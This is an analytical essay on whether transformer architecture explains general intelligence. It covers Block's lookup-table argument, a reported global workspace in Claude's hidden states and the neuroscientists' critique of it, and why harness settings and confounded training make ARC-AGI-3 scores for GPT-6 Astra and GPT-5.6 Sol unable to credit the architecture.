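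To show that attention is necessary, researchers would have to find that models without it do worse on unfamiliar reasoning problems than models with it, after training on the same data with the same computation and equally careful tuning. The gap would also have to persist as the models grew. Even then, it might come from attention's proven advantage at looking things up in a text, which many reasoning tests require, rather than from something essential to intelligence.

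### Block's argument for looking inside

Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, calls transformers the best computational model of higher mental functions, partly because they perform better than any other. That is a good reason for neuroscientists to study them, but it doesn't show that transformers produce their answers in anything like the way a brain does, or in a way that deserves to be called intelligent.

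Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. It would pass any hour-long test of conversation, yet the only intelligence involved is that of the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the process that produces it.

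No real computer could be Block's machine. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 tokens. If only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were sensible, there would still be 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ sensible texts, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block didn't need the machine to be practical, because a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour.

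The practical worry is that a model might act as a partial lookup table, storing common cases, covering many others with shortcuts, and doing well on any test that resembles its training text. New questions can expose some of this reliance on stored cases and shortcuts, but no finite set of questions can rule it out.

Experiments on hidden states can sometimes rule out a lookup table as the explanation for a model's answer to a particular question. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude's hidden states did so, because a table of questions and answers has no intermediate entry to swap. Another example is a model that Adam Karvonen trained on chess games in text notation. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, were impressed that its hidden states encoded the whole board and an estimate of the opponent's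 skill, although the model had only received lists of moves.

Mechanistic findings of this kind are the best answer to Block, but they show only that a model computes certain answers instead of retrieving them. A pocket calculator does this too, so to conclude that a model has general intelligence, we would also need to know how widely it can apply what it computes.

### Does Claude have a global workspace?

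Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic make the most ambitious claim on this question in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare the middle layers of Claude with a theory of conscious access in the brain.

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision, language and movement, which mostly work in parallel and in isolation. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. A person can then talk about that information, keep it in mind and use it for any task.

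Entry is competitive and sudden. When a stimulus is strong enough for someone to become aware of it, activity in widespread parts of the brain jumps after about a quarter of a second and then sustains itself. Researchers call this ignition. A subliminal stimulus causes only a brief local response.

Gurnee and colleagues report that the representations they find with the Jacobian lens share five properties with the contents of this workspace. The model can name them, bring them up when instructed, reason with them and use the same one for many tasks. They also make up only a small part of its hidden state, less than 10% of the variance in any layer according to Dehaene and colleagues.

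One experiment shows how these representations differ from the rest. While Claude was reading a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered "French". It also gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. So Claude used one representation to answer several kinds of question, but relied on something else for the routine work of continuing the text.

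General intelligence is not among the five properties Gurnee and colleagues describe. They also do not claim to have found the brain's whole architecture in Claude, which has no obviously separate input processors and broadcasts information in one pass up the layers instead of through loops. They are unsure whether competition for the workspace is as sharp as in the brain, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

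In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in research on consciousness. They are most interested in the fact that the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it. This suggests to them that it may be a general solution to the problem of flexible processing that both brains and artificial networks arrive at.

Their objections are fairly specific, and some of them led Anthropic to run new analyses:

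- The paper had not shown ignition. Later analyses found that early layers represent both readings of ambiguous evidence, while later ones quickly settle on one.
- The workspace seemed too large, at about 25 concepts, compared with the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. Many of the 25 turned out to overlap, and the later estimate is about six separate ideas.
- A transformer has no activity that sustains itself, as the brain's loops do. Successive layers and written tokens can make up for this in part.
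- Claude has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting trace in its connections.

Dehaene and Naccache helped create the theory that these results support, so they are not neutral judges. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, call the results significant but remain unsure about parts of the case for a workspace.

### What a shared format would show

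Suppose there are 100 ways for a text to imply France without naming it and 50 kinds of question about France. A model that linked each description directly to each kind of question would have to learn 5,000 combinations. With a shared representation of France, it needs only 100 links into that representation and 50 out of it. It can then answer a question about France even if the question and the description never appeared together in training. This is a real form of generalisation that Block's table lacks.

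But all the parts in this example are familiar. The model already represents France and can retrieve a country's capital or currency. In an unfamiliar domain, it may have to form a new concept and work out a new operation on it. The Jacobian lens can hardly show this happening, because it has directions only for tokens in the existing vocabulary.

Even among familiar facts, the format is not fully shared. Transformers trained on invented facts could often answer a question that named a person, but not one where they first had to work out who the person was. A workspace may also help with general reasoning without being enough for it, since Dehaene and Naccache attribute one to other animals, most of which cannot solve unfamiliar algebra problems.

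In a more direct experiment, researchers would invent a game with unnamed objects and new rules, explain both in the prompt, and look for the representations the model forms. They would then replace one object's representation with a second object's. If the model applied the second object's rules, and did so in many games, this would be strong evidence that the shared format extends to new material.

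### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores

ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a system plays unfamiliar games. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what a player has learned in earlier ones. The designers ran a program that played at random for a million steps to make sure random play would not solve any level after the first. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

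The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline, so a system that solves a level by trying everything scores badly. Reasoning and internal tool calls don't count as actions. People can also score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

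The comparison that spread in September, and that Raschka repeats, sets GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Both scores are real, but they come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each frame and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves its private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories, and 62.7% with the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model selects. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's 7.8% also came from the standard harness.

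| Model | Games | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

New settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games without any change to its weights or layers. If they helped by the same factor on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 22% there. Astra scores much higher on either comparison. Chollet told The Decoder that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

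The surrounding software can also greatly improve a small model's performance. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone contest, which ran until 30 June, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the full competition in December with 72.56%. That is higher than Astra's score with the standard harness, though the two were probably tested on different games.

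### Why the scores cannot credit the architecture

Suppose someone takes the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% as evidence for a new architecture, such as looped layers. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra has one. But even if it does, Astra also differs from Sol in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. If we group data, training and scale under "training", there are four possible models, and only two of them have a score:

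| | Sol's training | Astra's training |
|---|---|---|
| Sol's architecture | 7.8% | ? |
| Astra's architecture | ? | 62.7% |

The published scores fit three explanations of the gain equally well. If Sol's architecture with Astra's training scored 60%, nearly all the gain would come from training. If it scored 10%, and Astra's architecture with Sol's training scored 60%, the gain would come from the architecture. If both combinations scored 10%, the gain would require the two changes together.

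A controlled comparison would supply the missing results. Researchers would train both architectures on the same data with the same amount of computation, tune each equally well and repeat the training from several random starting points. All the models would then get the same later training and the same harness, and be tested on games designed after the training data was collected. Researchers would also need to test several model sizes, because an advantage in small models may vanish in large ones. The comparison of looped and ordinary 28- and 112-layer models followed part of this plan at a modest scale, and the result depended on whether the looped model was compared with an ordinary model of equal size or of equal depth.

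New games matter because developers can train models on imitations of a benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could generate, solve and check millions of similar puzzles, and suggests that this happened with the two earlier versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. In one of those tests, Gemini 3 used the standard numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

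Astra's play contains evidence of how it succeeded. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact rules, written in its own shorthand, and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a longtime advocate of systems that build symbolic models of the world, welcomes this as vindication but asks how robust the ability is. Because the shorthand is text that the model writes and reads back, it is evidence about the whole system, not only about what the layers do in one pass.

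ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. A perfect score shows that a system can learn this kind of game very efficiently, which is a large part of what Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

### Uneven ability

Outside ARC-AGI-3, Astra's progress was less even. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 in September, the same as Sol, on an index of many tasks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It made up fewer answers on a knowledge test and did better at long office tasks, but it got worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long texts.

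*ARC-AGI-3* explains this unevenness by arguing that models reason well only where they have enough knowledge and where answers could be checked exactly during training, while human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge. This overstates how general human reasoning is. In Peter Wason's card puzzle, most people fail to work out which cards would test an abstract rule, but most succeed when the same puzzle is about who is old enough to drink beer. Astra's results, which came after the paper, also weaken its claim that such models can barely handle new domains.

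A small example shows how training data alone can produce this pattern. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. It solved 99.9% of new random boards. There are more than ten trillion boards, so it can't have memorised them, and it isn't a lookup table by Block's standard.

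Yet the model failed on a board that was one move from the solution. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop, and gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. These boards were difficult because the model had almost never seen any like them, not because of its layers. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a test on random boards would almost certainly have missed the problem too.
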